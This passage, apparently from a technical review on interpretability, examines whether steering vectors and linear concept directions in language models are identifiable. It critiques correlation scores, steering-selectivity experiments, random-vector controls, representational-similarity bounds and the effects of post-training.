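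The MCC can also be high when concepts are missing, because it averages only over matched pairs. In one test, a code that recovered only one of ten concepts still scored 1. When several coordinates share a concept, the score can instead be too low. For example, if a code stores the sine and cosine of a concept instead of its value, the two together determine the concept, but neither correlates with it perfectly. The MCC was about 0.85 with two coordinates per concept and about 0.65 with ten, even though no information was lost. This may partly explain why the larger SSAE codes steered well despite a lower MCC.

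Chance can produce a high score too. When Joshi, Saulus and colleagues used random numbers as the learned coordinates, the MCC reached 0.83 with half as many coordinates as samples. They derive an approximate lower bound for the score of pure noise,

√(2 ln m / n) for m coordinates and n samples,

which holds when coordinates far outnumber concepts. They conclude that the MCC is unreliable whenever m/n is 0.1 or more. Their formula doesn't support such a general rule, because it depends on the logarithm of m. At a ratio of 0.5, it gives 0.48 for 10 coordinates and 20 samples, but only 0.05 for 4,096 coordinates and 8,192 samples. For a code with 2,304 coordinates, the width of Gemma-2-2B, and 100 samples, it gives 0.39. A score of 0.9 on 100 word pairs, like the SSAE's, is well above this level, but a score of 0.5 might not mean much. Their other recommendation is safer, which is to calculate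 the score of a random code of the same size and report it next to the real one.

### Whether good scores predict selective steering

Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, tested whether coordinates that match known concepts can also steer those concepts separately. They used a grammar to generate 382,459 training sentences and 1,007 test sentences, each labelled with four concepts: voice, tense, sentiment (positive, neutral or negative) and domain (news, science, fantasy or other). They varied the correlation between positive sentiment and the science domain in the training data, then trained probes and several kinds of sparse autoencoder on activations from Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B.

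Probes had the highest MCC until the correlation reached 0.9. Among the methods that did not use labels, the SSAE was the best or close to it, and its score stayed steady even when the correlation was 1. Mueller and colleagues say the SSAE's theory predicts this, but the theorem doesn't cover a correlation of 1, because no pair then changes one concept without the other. The steady score may therefore have another cause.

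In further measurements, most autoencoder features predicted only one concept, but each concept was spread over many features. A probe generally needed about ten features before its accuracy levelled off. Because individual features were so specific, the researchers expected that steering one would leave the other concepts mostly unchanged.

The test raises the feature that correlates best with each concept value, such as "past tense", to five times its highest activation in the training data. Probes on the final layer then measure how the log odds of every concept value change. The selectivity score is the change in the target divided by the sum of the changes in all values of the other concepts. The table gives results for a correlation of 0.1 in the training data, with the mean over concept values first and the best value in brackets.

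| Method | Pythia-70M | Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU autoencoder | 0.29 (0.38) | 0.25 (0.36) |
| Top-K autoencoder | 0.84 (1.01) | 0.45 (0.60) |
| SSAE | 0.29 (0.50) | 0.37 (0.80) |

A selectivity of 0.37 means that the unintended changes add up to 2.7 times the intended one. The sum covers seven to nine concept values, so the average unintended change is 30% to 39% of the intended one, which is still far from selective. Raising the correlation in the training data to 0.9 did not consistently make selectivity worse.

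When Mueller and colleagues steered two features at once, the result was almost exactly the sum of the two separate effects, with an R² of at least 0.98 in every setting. Interactions between features therefore do not explain the side effects. A vector can change more than one concept even if its effects are additive. In the running example, the biased vector (1.5, 0.5) changes both gender and formality, although its effects add exactly to those of any other vector.

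One possible explanation is that the correlation scores only measure how well a code detects a concept, while steering depends on the decoder. Suppose the first and third entries of a three-entry code both equal gender, and the second equals formality. The decoder columns (2, 1), (1, 1) and (−1, −1) reconstruct every activation, because the first and third add up to (1, 0), the steering direction for gender, and the second is the steering direction for formality. Every entry correlates perfectly with one concept, so the MCC is 1. But steering with the first entry alone adds (2, 1), which raises gender and formality by one unit each. A sparsity penalty discourages this code because it uses an unnecessary entry, but milder versions of the problem seem possible when about ten features share a concept. Mueller and colleagues also cite earlier work in which the features that detected a concept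 in the input had almost no overlap with those that controlled it in the output.

The experiment covers four concepts in artificial sentences, so it doesn't measure how often such side effects occur in ordinary text. But it shows that neither a good correlation score nor additive effects are enough to establish selective steering.

### Judging a vector by behaviour alone

Venkatesh and Kurapath argue that a model's behaviour cannot identify a unique steering vector. They define two vectors as equivalent if they produce the same outputs for every prompt and every steering strength, and state that every steering vector has infinitely many equivalents. Their main argument concerns the directions that the sensitivity matrix J sends to zero, which form its null space. They computed mean difference vectors at the middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-3B from 50 pairs of prompts per trait. For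 formality, one prompt in each pair asked for a professional and formal message about a topic, and the other asked for a casual and informal one.

The proof covers less than the definition requires, because J describes only the effect of very small changes. Suppose the third coordinate of an activation affects the output only when it exceeds 3. At an activation of (2, 2, 0), the direction of the third coordinate is then in the null space of J, so (1, 0, 0) and (1, 0, 5) are equivalent to first order. But adding the second vector at full strength raises the third coordinate to 5, so its effect on the output differs from the first vector's. This gap matters because people usually steer with vectors large enough to change the text visibly.

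A second gap is whether different prompts leave the same dimensions invisible. In an appendix, Venkatesh and Kurapath illustrate their argument with a 4,096-dimensional model in which every prompt is sensitive to the same 3,200 dimensions and so has the same 896-dimensional null space. The result depends on this overlap. Two randomly oriented 896-dimensional subspaces of a 4,096-dimensional space share only the zero vector, so if the null spaces were unrelated, two prompts would remove all the ambiguity. Real null spaces probably overlap to some extent, but how much has to be measured.

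The current version of the paper estimates the null space from the covariance of activations over 200 prompts. This does not measure the overlap, since later layers may be very sensitive to a direction in which activations rarely vary. And if each prompt contributes one activation, the covariance matrix has at least 3,897 null directions out of 4,096 for any model.

### What the random additions show

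Venkatesh and Kurapath's main evidence is that adding a random orthogonal vector of length 1 to the steering vector v barely changes the trait scores. The average difference (Cohen's d) was 0.12 to 0.13 standard deviations.

A trait score would barely respond to most random vectors even if J had no null space. The score is a single number, so its first-order response to steering is the inner product of the steering vector with one sensitivity vector. The 4,095 directions orthogonal to that vector leave the score unchanged to first order, though each may change other aspects of the text. A random unit vector typically has a component of only 0.016 along the sensitivity vector, so it would have about 1.6% of v's effect if v were a unit vector pointing along the sensitivity vector. The experiment therefore shows only that many vectors affect one trait about equally, not that they produce the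 same outputs.

An earlier version of the paper nearly makes this point. It estimates that only 20% to 25% of a random vector's squared length lies in the null space, and suggests that the rest changes the output in incoherent ways that average out. If so, v and the altered vector would not be equivalent by the paper's definition. An appendix to the current version reports that the added vector moved the output scores about as much as steering did.

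A small d could also mean that v hardly changes the trait. If v raises formality by only 0.2 standard deviations compared with unsteered text, a difference of 0.12 is more than half of that effect. The current version includes the comparison with unsteered text only in a test of different steering strengths, not in the main comparison.

This omission matters most for a result in the earlier version, which covered formality, politeness and humour. In that version, Venkatesh and Kurapath also steered with the random orthogonal vector alone, which achieved 95.6% to 101.5% of the efficacy of v. A random vector contains no information about formality, so it would be surprising if it made text more formal by as much as v does. A simpler explanation is that the percentages compare raw scores and that neither vector changes them much. For example, if text scores 0.60 unsteered, 0.61 when steered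 with v and 0.60 when steered with a random vector, the ratio of the steered scores is 98%, even though the random vector has no effect.

The earlier version also predicted that if two vectors are equivalent, the scores of their outputs should be highly correlated across prompts. With ten random vectors per trait, the average correlations ranged from 0.02 to 0.41, which does not support equivalence. The low values could be explained by randomness in text generation or by crude measurement, since the scores came from lists of marker words and features such as sentence length.

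The paper's claims changed between versions. *On the Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, the earlier version, states in its conference abstract that orthogonal perturbations achieve 95–100% of the original efficacy. The abstract also names four assumptions under which steering vectors could become identifiable: statistical independence, sparsity, data from several environments and consistency across layers. The earlier version left a systematic test of all four to future work. The current version has "Non-Identifiability" in its title, covers five traits instead of three, and reports average effect sizes slightly larger than the earlier 0.100 for Llama and 0.080 for Qwen.

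### Different vectors with similar effects

The current version also compares two ways of extracting a vector from the same prompts, the mean difference and the first principal component. The two vectors had similar effects on the trait scores, even though the cosine between them ranged from −0.54 (an angle of 123 degrees) to +0.32 across traits and models.

This could again mean that neither vector steers much, but two such vectors can also both work. If they are on opposite sides of the sensitivity vector, each 61 degrees from it, both have a cosine of 0.48 with it. Each then changes the trait by 48% of the maximum possible for a vector of the same length. To decide between these explanations, a researcher would have to compare text steered with each vector to unsteered text and to text steered with random vectors of the same length. Subtracting the vectors would also help, because a vector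 that raises formality when added should lower it when subtracted, at least for small steering strengths.

Even if both vectors work, one may be a better estimate of a steering direction, because they may affect other concepts differently. A single trait score does not measure those differences. Researchers can also use clean pairs to distinguish vectors that steer identically, as in the earlier example of (1, 0, 0) and (1, 0, 5). Venkatesh and Kurapath assume that the researcher can observe activations at the chosen layer, but their formal condition for equivalence compares only outputs.

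The pairs, layer and token position therefore uniquely determine the mean difference vector. It is still uncertain whether the pairs are clean and whether the activations are linear in the concepts, and behavioural equivalence has no bearing on either question.

Paired activations can identify a concept's direction without showing whether the model uses it. Suppose a set of pairs differs only in length, and the model stores length in a coordinate it does not use. The pairs then determine the direction of length perfectly, but adding that direction to an activation has no effect on the generated text.

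### Comparing contrastive and random perturbations

In *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) tested whether later layers respond differently to concept directions than to arbitrary ones. They computed mean difference vectors from at least 30 matched pairs for concepts such as gender, sentiment, language and verb tense. They then took activations from 30 short pieces of web text at an early layer and rotated each one towards a direction while keeping its length constant, so that the perturbations were the same size for every direction. They measured the response as how far the activation moved at the second-to-last layer.

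The three kinds of control were uniformly random directions, principal components of the activations, and averages of 30 differences between randomly paired texts. The last is the strictest because it is averaged in the same way as a contrastive vector and reflects the same spread of activations, differing only in that its pairs don't all share a concept.

Small rotations had little effect in any direction, and the response rose sharply beyond a certain angle. In Gemma-2-9B, the gender and wealth directions produced a larger response than random directions did at every angle, for at least 63% of the texts. A strong response does not show that a direction corresponds to one concept, since a mixture of two concepts could also have one. The researchers therefore measured how large a perturbation had to be to cross a threshold when they combined two directions. Let x and y be the parts of the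 perturbation along the two directions, each divided by the amount needed to cross the threshold in that direction alone. They fitted the curve

|x|^p + |y|^p = 1.

With p = 2, only the overall size of the scaled perturbation matters, so neither direction is special. With p above 2, a mixture has to be larger than a perturbation along either direction alone. The researchers found that p was about 2.3 for contrastive directions across six models and about 2 for random directions and principal components. For sparse autoencoder features, p was above 2 but lower than for contrastive directions. In a toy model with known features, p fell towards 2 as they rotated the directions away from the true ones.

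This test measures whether a vector is pure more directly than a trait score does, and it needs no labels for the perturbed texts. But the effect is small. If two directions are equally sensitive, p = 2.3 means that an even mixture has to be only about 5% larger than a perturbation along one of them to have the same effect. The test also doesn't identify which concept a direction represents, so a vector that seems to be about gender but actually follows formality could pass.

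Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim also steered with a mixture of the wealth and gender directions, which produced text that was both poverty-themed and feminine. Coherent text is therefore not evidence that a vector contains only one concept. The researchers say that interpretable steering alone does not establish that a direction corresponds to a feature of the model.

Random directions can seem meaningful. *Many Are My Names* (2026), a study of sparse autoencoder features connected with a chatbot's persona, tested 50 random directions at each of three layers, scaled to match the activations of real features. Between 40% and 72% passed the study's initial screen, and some appeared to steer towards themes such as "Burdens" or "Simplification". But 69% to 85% of the random directions had a consistent effect in fewer than four groups of steering tests, compared with 21% to 26% of the real features.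 None of the random directions produced the assistant persona, the study's main interest. The comparison somewhat favours the real features because the researchers had already filtered them. Even so, a theme in a few steered texts is weak evidence that a direction is meaningful unless random directions are tested for comparison.

### Which tests support which claim

"This vector represents gender" can mean that the vector changes gender, measures gender, or equals the difference between clean gender pairs. The next table applies these tests to the running example, with an unused third coordinate added for text length. Activations become (c₁ + c₂, c₂, h), where h is the number of words.

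| Vector | Change in gender | Change in formality | Equals the difference of a clean pair | Inner product measures only gender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0) | 1 | 0 | Yes | No |
| (1.5, 0.5, 0) | 1 | 0.5 | No | No |
| (1, 0, 5) | 1 | 0 | No | No |
| (1, −1, 0) | 2 | −1 | No | Yes |

All four vectors raise gender, so a behavioural test that measures only gender can't rule any of them out. Measuring formality as well rules out the second and fourth, and comparing the first and third with a clean pair rules out the third. No vector passes every test because the steering and reading directions differ, so each direction requires separate evidence.

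For a steering direction, convincing evidence would combine three results:

- The vector changes the target concept compared with unsteered text, and does so more than control vectors of the same length. The controls should include averages of randomly paired differences.
- Other concepts stay nearly fixed for each unit of change in the target. The most important ones to measure are those that often accompany the target in ordinary text, because the pairs are most likely to contain them.
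- The vector matches the mean difference over new pairs from a different source, with different wording and format. This result can exclude components that do not affect the output.

For a reading direction, the inner product should predict the concept in new texts where the other concepts vary independently of it. A high correlation on texts where gender and formality vary together is not enough, as the MCC example showed.

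These tests can exclude only the alternatives that researchers measure or vary. Suppose female characters were younger than male ones in both the original and the new pairs, and nobody measured age. A vector that changes both gender and age would then pass all three tests for a steering direction.

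## Whether trained language models meet the assumptions

The identifiability theorems compare models with exactly the same next-token probabilities. Marconato and colleagues point out that real models cannot fit text exactly because of their finite width and the softmax formula, so separately trained models will also differ from each other. Picozzi (2026), in *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable*, measured this difference for pairs of models with the same tokenizer, using the distance between the square roots of their probabilities. This distance ranges from 0 for identical predictions to 1.41 for predictions with no overlap. Its median over contexts was between 0.30 and 0.71, depending on the pair. If one model gives two words 50% each, a distance of 0.30 means the other model gives them 78% and 22%, and a distance of 0.71 means it gives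 one word more than 99% and the other less than 1%. The theorems are therefore useful for real models only if similar probabilities also imply similar representations.

### Models with nearly equal predictions

Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues showed in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity* that two models with nearly the same output distribution need not have linearly related embeddings. They measured the difference between the models by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is how much higher one model's average training loss is than the other's on text the other generated. For any positive KL divergence, however small, they constructed two models whose embeddings are far from linearly related.

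Their construction shuffles the token vectors. Suppose two models have the following unembeddings, and one of the four words should come next in each of four contexts. Each context's embedding is its word's unembedding divided by 10.

| Word | Model 5 | Model 6 |
|---|---|---|
| king | (10, 0) | (10, 0) |
| queen | (0, 10) | (−10, 0) |
| roi | (0, −10) | (0, −10) |
| reine | (−10, 0) | (0, 10) |

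Both models give the right word a probability of 0.9999 in every context, and the KL divergence between them is 0.0005. In Model 5, "queen" minus "king" and "reine" minus "roi" are both (−10, 10), so gender has a single direction. In Model 6 they are (−20, 0) and (0, 20), which are at right angles. No linear map relates the two models' embeddings, because the contexts for "king" and "reine" have opposite vectors in Model 5 but not in Model 6. The models differ only in which wrong words they make least likely, and this difference barely affects the loss.

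Models 5 and 6 would differ in their loss on contexts with more than one plausible continuation. Suppose "king" and "queen" should each have a probability of 50% after "Long live the". Model 5 can come very close to this with an embedding such as (1, 1). Model 6 can give them at most 25% each, because their unembeddings point in opposite directions, so its loss in this context is higher by at least 0.69. Ordinary text has many such contexts for common words like "he" and "she" but fewer for rare words, so the counterexample is a bigger concern for concepts that depend on rare words.

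In the paper's simulation, the KL divergence fell from 0.89 to 0.0001 as the unembeddings grew longer, while the mean canonical correlation between the embeddings never exceeded 0.001. Nielsen and colleagues also trained image classifiers with two-dimensional representations on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. In one model, trucks lay between cars and ships, and in another they lay between cars and horses. The two models had almost the same test loss (1.19 and 1.18), but the canonical correlation between their representations was only 0.55. This is weaker evidence than the theorem because the models made quite different predictions, with a KL divergence of about 1.1 between them.

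A third experiment, on an artificial task, was more encouraging because networks with wider hidden layers learned more similar distributions and representations. None of these experiments used language models.

### Which kind of closeness is enough

The sequel, *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity*, replaces the KL divergence with the typical difference between two models' logits, the scores before the softmax. It first shifts each model's logits to average zero over the vocabulary. Unlike the KL divergence, this distance gives unlikely tokens as much weight as likely ones. If the distance is small enough, the two models' embeddings must be nearly linearly related, and a linear probe that can read a concept in one model has a counterpart that can read it nearly as well in the other.

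Training doesn't minimize this distance, and a small KL divergence implies a small logit distance only if no token is too improbable. If τ is the smallest probability that either model gives to any token, then

(logit distance)² ≤ 4(log τ)²/τ × KL divergence.

With LLaMA-2's vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, τ is at most 1/32,000. Even at that maximum, a KL divergence of 0.01 allows a typical error of about 2 in every logit. If τ is 10⁻¹⁰, the same divergence allows an error of about 2,600, so the bound is useless in practice.

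The same paper tested the two measures using distillation, in which a student model learns to imitate a teacher. The teacher classified bird images into 33 classes, and a linear probe on its representation could also identify one of 33 attributes, such as the colour of the crest.

| Model | Accuracy on classes | Probe accuracy on attributes | Canonical correlation with teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
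| Teacher | 0.91 | 0.92 | – |
| Student trained on KL divergence | 0.93 | 0.06 | 0.42 |
| Student trained on absolute logit differences | 0.92 | 0.75 | 0.99 |
| Student trained on squared logit differences | 0.92 | 0.72 | 0.99 |

The first student classified birds slightly better than its teacher but lost almost all the linear information about attributes, given that guessing has an accuracy of 0.03. Optimization may partly explain the failure, because the two students trained on logits also reached a lower KL divergence from the teacher. The researchers leave experiments on language models to future work.

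Nelson and colleagues provide direct evidence for language models by comparing two training runs of Pythia-160M. They fitted the best linear map from one run's representation to the other's and found an average error of 13.1% of the representation's diameter. They describe the alignment as excellent, but the error was only 3.6% for a pair of masked autoencoders, which learn to fill in hidden parts of their input. Linear identifiability is thus a reasonable approximation for these two runs, but the error could still matter for a concept that accounts for little of the variation.

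### Diversity and weak directions

The usual argument that language models meet the diversity condition is that they have far more tokens than dimensions. Nielsen and colleagues note that GPT-2 has about 50,000 tokens and a width in the thousands at most. Park and colleagues' experiments provide indirect support, because the inverse covariance matrix they used exists only if the differences between unembeddings span the whole space. However, a computer can also invert a matrix that is very close to having no inverse.

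Nielsen and colleagues use a stricter version of the condition, which requires the differences between embeddings to span the whole d-dimensional space. GPT-2 narrowly fails it. Its last step before the output layer is layer normalization, which subtracts the average of the coordinates and then rescales and shifts each coordinate by learned amounts. All embeddings therefore satisfy the same linear equation, and their differences span at most d − 1 dimensions. The embeddings themselves can still span all d dimensions because of the learned shift, so GPT-2 can meet Marconato and colleagues' version. Losing one dimension in several hundred matters little in practice, but it shows that a large vocabulary does not guarantee every form of diversity.

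Weak directions are a more serious problem than missing ones. The error bound in *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* is proportional to

logit distance / σ_min,

where σ_min is the smallest singular value of any matrix made from d unembedding differences with a common reference token. It measures how close some set of d differences comes to being linearly dependent. For "he", "she" and "sir" in Model 1, σ_min is 0.62. In the earlier variant where "sir" and "he" differ by only (0, 0.01), it is 0.005, which makes the guarantee about 120 times weaker. A real vocabulary contains many near-duplicates, such as a word with and without a capital letter, so σ_min is probably tiny. The bound would then be very loose, even if a careful choice of tokens gave a good estimate of the linear map.

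Picozzi measured something close to this in trained models. For a given context, the covariance matrix of the unembeddings, weighted by the model's next-token probabilities, determines how much a small step in each direction changes the prediction. Picozzi standardized the unembeddings so that their raw scale did not affect the result, then ranked the directions by their effect. In models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, the effect fell roughly in proportion to 1/rank between ranks 2 and 80, so the 80th direction had about one fortieth the effect of the second.

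For small steps, the KL divergence grows with the square of the step size, so two models can differ about six times as much along the 80th direction as along the second for the same increase in loss. Training on varied text constrains the representation better than any single context does, because a direction that hardly affects the prediction after one context may affect it strongly after another. But if a concept rarely affects the next word, training will determine its direction poorly, even if the diversity condition holds exactly.

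### More regularity than the theorems guarantee

Because researchers see more parallel differences than the theorems guarantee, Marconato and colleagues infer that something beyond the next-token distribution limits which of the equivalent models training finds. Nelson and colleagues' comparison of Pythia runs also suggests this. They fitted both an unrestricted linear map and a rigid transformation, which can rotate, reflect, shift and uniformly rescale a representation but cannot change its angles. The rigid transformation had an error of 15.0%, only slightly above the linear map's 13.1%. It would have fitted far worse if the runs had differed as much as Models 1 and 3 do. The angles between major directions were therefore probably similar in both runs, although the loss does not determine them. This evidence is limited because the average error reveals little about low-variance directions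 and the two runs shared an architecture and a dataset.

A training algorithm can select among equivalent models by favoring short vectors. Suppose training also minimized the sum of the squared lengths of all embeddings and unembeddings. For the single text and three tokens in the earlier table, this sum is 9 in Model 1, 10 in Model 2 and 403 in Model 3, so the penalty would strongly favor the first two models over Model 3. If the diversity condition holds, the penalty also fixes the constant shift of the unembeddings, and the best solutions differ only by a rotation or reflection, so every cosine is determined. This is only an illustration, because real training penalizes weights instead of embeddings, if it penalizes anything.

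Picozzi found less agreement between models of different families. For ten models, Picozzi computed the distances between contexts, once from the next-token distributions and once from the activations, and checked whether different models ranked the distances in the same order. The average rank correlation was 0.88 for the distributions, 0.62 for activations in a middle layer and 0.61 for those in the last layer. The lower correlations for activations are compatible with linear identifiability, because a linear map can change which of two distances is larger. They also suggest that the agreement between runs of one model does not fully extend to models with different architectures and training data.

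### Steering in the middle layers

Steering usually takes place in the middle layers, which the theorems of Roeder et al. and Marconato et al. do not cover. Nielsen et al. describe the identifiability of intermediate representations as an open problem.

Nelson and colleagues have since proved a partial answer. Suppose that the model's outputs are uniquely determined, and that the layers after the chosen one stretch or shrink small distances by at most a factor of 1 + L. Then the activations at the chosen layer are determined up to a rigid transformation, with an error of

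ε = c Δ √(2L + L²),

where c and Δ are constants that do not depend on the model. If the later layers preserve all distances, L is 0 and so is the error. The square root makes the bound grow quickly: it equals 0.14 for a distortion of 1%, 0.46 for 10% and 1.73 for 100%. Sixteen layers that each stretched some distance by 10% could together stretch it by a factor of 4.6. Nelson and colleagues say that the condition is hard to test, though they cite evidence that common training techniques push networks towards preserving distances.

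The theorem's condition also excludes the unused directions that Venkatesh and Kurapath discuss. If later layers ignore a coordinate, they map activations that differ only in that coordinate to the same output. This shrinks the distance between them to zero, so no finite L is large enough.

Joshi and colleagues tested their sparse shift autoencoder on different layers of the 32-layer model Llama-3.1-8B. They added a learned steering vector to the activation for one text and computed the cosine between the result and the activation for the text's counterpart. The cosine was highest at the last layer and almost as high around layers 13 to 15. This fits the common experience that steering works well in the middle of a model, and it suggests that a constant vector also approximates the change in a concept in those layers.

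One weakness of this test is that two texts that differ in one concept have similar activations even without steering. If one activation has length 10 and the difference between the two is orthogonal to it with length 1, their cosine similarity is 0.995. Comparing layers would require this baseline for each one. The test also doesn't measure how later layers use the vector.

Let J now be the matrix of sensitivities of the final embedding to the middle-layer activation. Adding a small vector v to that activation changes the embedding by approximately Jv. Picozzi found that linear approximations of this kind predict the effect of small perturbations well. Across 99 combinations of model, depth and prompt, the ratio of the measured to the predicted change in the output ranged from 0.95 to 1.22, with a median of 1.00.

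But J depends on the prompt. Suppose the final layer is the same as Model 1's, and v = (1, 0) in the middle layer. For one prompt, J is the identity matrix, so the embedding moves by (1, 0) and only gender changes. For another, J has the rows (1, 0) and (0.5, 1), so the embedding moves by (1, 0.5), which raises both gender and formality by half a unit. A vector that represents gender perfectly in the middle layer can therefore have side effects that vary between prompts. For larger vectors, the linear approximation may also fail.

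### Curved features and crowded spaces

Under the linear representation hypothesis, z = Ac, each concept adds a multiple of a fixed vector to z. Some of the theorems also require these vectors to be linearly independent.

Marconato and colleagues mention circular representations of tokens as an exception to the first demand. Suppose a model places the seven days of the week evenly around a circle. The differences between consecutive days all have the same length, but each is rotated 51 degrees from the one before, so Monday→Tuesday and Thursday→Friday are 154 degrees apart. The seven differences add up to zero because the full cycle returns to its starting point, so averaging them would give a steering vector of zero even though the model represents the days perfectly. Moving every day forward by one would require rotating the activation instead of adding a constant.

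Treating the horizontal and vertical positions on the circle as two separate concepts makes the representation linear again. But a writer could not change either one alone in a text, and changing only one in the representation usually gives a point off the circle, which doesn't represent any day. Concepts with two values, such as singular and plural, avoid this problem because two points always lie on a line. They can still fail the linear hypothesis if the difference between the two points depends on the other concepts in the text.

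The second requirement is hard to meet because language may involve far more concepts than a model has dimensions. Joshi and colleagues' subtraction avoids part of this difficulty, because only the concepts that change within pairs then need independent vectors. Their largest artificial dataset had 135 such concepts, far fewer than the number of dimensions in a typical language model, and at most three changed in any pair.

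Subtraction doesn't resolve the ambiguity in the model itself. If we add a third concept, age, to the running example, the columns for gender, formality and age are (1, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 1), and the formality column is the sum of the other two. Clean gender pairs still have the difference (1, 0). But raising formality by one unit and lowering age by one unit also moves the activation by (1, 1) − (0, 1) = (1, 0). Later layers cannot distinguish the two changes, so even a perfectly estimated steering vector has an ambiguous effect. Gender also has no exact reading direction, because no nonzero vector in a plane is orthogonal to both (1, 1) and (0, 1).

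Real models may reduce such ambiguity by using only a few concepts at a time and giving them nearly orthogonal vectors. Suppose a model represents each of many concepts as a random unit vector in 4,096 dimensions, and a researcher measures a concept by the inner product of the model's activation with that concept's vector. If 100 other concepts are active with strength 1, their combined interference is typically about 0.16. If 4,096 are active, it is about 1, as large as the signal from a concept of strength 1. The error in this measurement therefore depends more on how many concepts are active in a text than on how many the model can represent.

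### Training on ordinary text

Many results in causal representation learning rely on data from several known conditions or on observations before and after an intervention. Ordinary training text is not labeled by condition or intervention. It contains translations, revised drafts and paraphrases, but the next-token objective does not pair them or require their differences to be sparse.

This matters for the stronger claim that training alone recovers the true concepts, but it doesn't affect the theorems about next-token training or what we can learn from clean pairs about a trained model. Nelson and colleagues prove a result of this type, but they assume that the model reconstructs its input perfectly, that the concepts are independent and not normally distributed, and that the process generating data from concepts nearly preserves distances. A next-token predictor does not reconstruct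 its input, and concepts in text are rarely independent.

They also tried to match coordinates across training runs without labels, using independent component analysis, which looks for statistically independent coordinates. For the two Pythia runs, the error was 21.9% when they only reordered the original coordinates, 20.2% after independent component analysis, and 15.0% with the best rigid transformation. Independent component analysis therefore closed about a quarter of the gap between reordering and the best rigid transformation, compared with 59% for the masked autoencoders. Its assumptions seem to fit language models less well, which makes pairs or some other source of information more important.

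The lack of interventions can also leave a model without a separate direction for each concept. If female characters in the training text were always formal and male characters always informal, a model could predict every next word with a single variable for both concepts. A researcher could still write a pair that changes only gender, but one of the two texts would be unlike anything in training, so the difference vector would reflect how the model extrapolates. Real text is much more varied, though some combinations of concepts may be rare enough to cause the same problem.

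### After post-training

Most deployed models get further training after learning to predict text, often by reinforcement learning, which rewards good replies. The linear identifiability theorem still formally applies to them, because it concerns the softmax formula and not the training objective.

Next-token training has a single best distribution, that of the text, which gives a reason to expect models trained this way to have identical probabilities. This reason does not carry over to training on a reward, because many distributions can be equally good. For example, if "yes" and "Yes" earn the same reward, a model that always writes "yes" does as well as one that alternates between them.

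Developers often add a penalty for moving away from the original model, which makes the best distribution unique again. For replies of one token, if the penalty is β times the KL divergence from the original probabilities p₀, the best new probabilities p satisfy

log [p(y₁ | x) / p(y₂ | x)] = log [p₀(y₁ | x) / p₀(y₂ | x)] + [r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)]/β,

where r is the reward. If the reward doesn't depend on gender, the log odds of "he" against "she" stay the same. Word pairs that the reward treats differently can change a lot: with β = 0.1, a difference in reward of 0.2 raises their log odds by 2. In longer replies, the rewards of later tokens matter too, so even "he" and "she" can shift if they tend to lead to different continuations.

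This suggests that post-training disturbs the directions for refusal and sycophancy, which are close to what developers try to change, more than those for grammar and capitalization, which have little to do with most rewards. But the formula describes only the probabilities, and a model can produce the same probabilities with the old vectors, with new ones, or with changes in earlier layers.

Steering works on some post-trained models when researchers compute the vector from the same model. Panickssery and colleagues steered Llama 2 Chat this way, and Liu, Gong and colleagues found that difference vectors also matched probes in DeepSeek-R1 models. These results show that contrastive vectors can be useful after post-training, but not that a vector computed before post-training would still work afterward.

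The distillation experiments in *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* show that a student model can imitate its teacher's outputs without preserving the teacher's linear concepts. Fine-tuning probably preserves them better, because a fine-tuned model starts with the original model's weights and a distilled student usually does not. A direct test would compute vectors from the same pairs before and after post-training and apply both to the final model. Comparing their effects on the target concept and on other concepts would be more informative than measuring their cosine similarity, because later layers can change how they respond to a vector even if its direction stays the same.
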